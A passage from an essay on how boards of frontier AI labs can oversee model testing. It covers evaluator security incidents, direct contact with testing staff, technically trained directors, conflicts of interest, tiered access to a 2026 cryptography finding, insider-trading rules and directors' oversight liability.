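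Outside evaluators also create a security risk, because someone who breaks into one might reach several labs' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public AI models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Evaluating on site reduces this risk because the evidence can stay on the lab's own machines.

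### Direct contact with staff

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor or evaluator finds it. One employee, for example, told Tasha McCauley about the GPT-4 test in India. Both labs have reporting lines, but directors who wait for someone to use them are relying on luck.

Outside directors can also question testing staff directly. At each meeting, they could spend half an hour with the head of model testing without the chief executive or other managers in the room. If this happens every time, nobody looks disloyal for attending. Each quarter, they could also ask two or three randomly chosen testers what worries them most and what they would test with another month. If the directors draw the names on the morning of the interviews, managers can't easily prepare the testers.

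A lab could send each written concern to an outside director and the head of internal audit at the same time. The channel should accept worries about surprising results as well as accusations of rule-breaking. The director should reply within a few days, because employees who hear nothing will assume that managers blocked the message. Some will call a reporter instead, like the employees who described out-of-touch executives to Axios.

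Such channels do little to hide who sent a message when only a few people, say four testers, saw the result. Some employees will also be wrong or have a grudge. Sutskever's memo showed how persuasive secondhand evidence can look to directors who have nothing to compare it with. Directors should check a serious accusation against the original documents before confronting anyone. In an emergency, they can suspend the risky activity while they check.

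### Directors who can read the evidence

A director with technical training can notice what a report leaves out. If a report said that a model had not given a dangerous answer, a director from finance might accept that, while Paul Christiano, for example, would probably ask how hard the testers had tried to get one. That question might take a minute to ask and keep directors from being falsely reassured for weeks.

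One expert isn't enough, though. The other directors may defer to that person on everything, so that one person's mistake becomes the board's. Experts can also share the blind spots of the staff they supervise, because many of them trained in the same few labs. A safety committee could reduce both problems by having two or three advisers of its own, paid from a budget that managers don't control. The advisers could recalculate important figures, such as METR's 1.97, and give directors a page of questions before each meeting.

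Expertise often comes with conflicts of interest. The people who best understand frontier models tend to have worked for a lab, own shares in one, have close friends at one or advise a government. Directors with other careers have conflicts too. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, also runs the drug company Novartis. If an unreleased model became much better at designing drugs, the committee would need to discuss it because the same skill might help someone design a toxin, but the finding would also be relevant to Novartis's business.

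Directors with a conflict of interest usually recuse themselves by leaving the discussion and not voting. Recusal comes too late if a director has already read the report, so the lab's lawyers should compare each sensitive notice with the directors' declared interests before sending it. Managers should not make the final decision about who receives the notice, because they could use a supposed conflict to exclude an awkward director. The chair of the safety committee could decide and record the reason, and another outside director could decide when the chair has the conflict.

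### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

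Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Officials in two countries therefore knew about an unreleased capability before the public did. The two chief executives presumably knew too, but nothing public shows whether either company's outside directors, the LTBT or the SSC did, or whether they heard before the officials.

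Leaving the directors out would be hard to defend. A model that weakens widely used cryptography has a dangerous ability, and its developer has to decide who may keep using it, how to protect the model from theft, when to tell the government and what to tell the public. Directors could judge all of these questions without seeing the mathematics.

Secrecy is still a serious concern. Even knowing that a weakness exists can help an attacker, because it shows that the search is worth the effort. How much risk the directors add depends on how many people already know. In October 2026 Anthropic had four trustees and four directors who were not executives. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it. If ten employees know, the chance of a leak is about 10%, and telling all eight trustees and directors raises it to 17%. If 300 employees know, the chance is already 95%, and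 telling the eight adds less than half a percentage point.

Managers therefore have a reasonable argument for limiting what directors learn about the most closely held secrets, but almost none for limiting what directors learn about a model that hundreds of engineers are using.

### How much detail to give whom

Gomez and colleagues list three ways to control auditors' access to sensitive material: tiers of access, clean rooms, and limits on how long and how much an auditor can read. A clean room is a secure place where people can examine material but can't take it away. A lab could use the same methods for its directors, as in this example based on the cryptography finding.

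| Level | What it contains | Who reads it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | How serious the weakness is, how sure staff are, who knows and what managers plan to do | All outside directors and trustees without a conflict | On a secure device, with no copies |
| Evidence | The algorithms affected, the likely cost of an attack, the test results and any dissent | The safety committee and its advisers | In a reading room at the lab |
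| Method | The mathematics or code that an attacker could use | One qualified director or adviser | On a computer with no network connection |

The person who sees the method has to confirm to the other directors that the summary is fair. Otherwise, managers could describe a grave weakness as a minor one and cite security as the reason nobody may check. Managers should be able to withhold the method from most directors, but never the existence of the finding, its severity or the decision it affects. The lab should also log who reads what in the reading room. The log would help investigators if something leaks and show whether the directors read the evidence.

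If the government classified a finding, directors without security clearances could not lawfully read the classified details. Defense contractors have long faced this problem, and their boards can pass a resolution excluding some directors from classified information while cleared directors oversee the classified work. A frontier lab should get clearances for at least two outside directors before it needs them, since the process can take months.

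### Trading on what directors know

A summary without dangerous detail can still be valuable to a trader. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply around the announcement of findings that reportedly did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance. Anyone who had read a one-line notice the day before could have traded on it for a profit.

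US law bars directors from trading their own company's shares while they know material facts that the public doesn't. Companies usually add blackout periods and require a lawyer's approval for trades at other times. Directors can instead set up a trading plan, but only when they know no such facts, and they must then wait at least 90 days before the first trade.

Frequent safety reports would make these rules a burden, because a director who received a market-moving notice every month or two might seldom be free to trade or set up a plan. Directors might then prefer not to hear things the lab needs them to know. The cleanest solution is for directors to agree to keep their shares until some months after they leave the board. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they don't have this problem with its shares.

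Trading other companies' shares can also lead to an insider trading case. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive, liable for insider trading because he learned that a larger firm was about to buy his company and bet that a similar company's shares would rise. A lab director who read about a cryptographic weakness and then sold bank shares would risk the same kind of case, and selling Bitcoin might break a similar rule in commodities law. The lab's lawyers should therefore send a list of investments that readers may not trade with each sensitive notice. They should apply the list to trustees, advisers and outside evaluators too, and keep it general enough not to reveal the secret.

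### Would reports only expose directors to lawsuits?

Some lawyers would advise against much of this, because directors who ignore a warning are more likely to be held liable under Delaware's duty of oversight than directors who never received one. They would argue that a report directors can't understand or act on protects nobody and gives shareholders' lawyers a dated document to use against the directors.

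The argument is right about the paper trail, but judges expect less than it implies. Directors must respond in good faith, as the McDonald's directors did, but they don't have to reach the correct technical answer. A lab director who reads a notice, asks an adviser what it means, questions the managers and records a decision is in a strong legal position even if the decision turns out badly.

Directors also don't need to understand how a model works to act usefully. In the invented case of the model that solved 48% of its hacking tasks, any director could have asked for the 11 unfinished tasks before 300 engineers got access. A board that can't do even that needs advisers or new members, and keeping it uninformed would only hide the problem.

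The objection is strongest for the LTBT, whose trustees can't halt a model themselves. But they can replace directors, and to use that power well, they have to know which warnings the directors received and how the directors responded.
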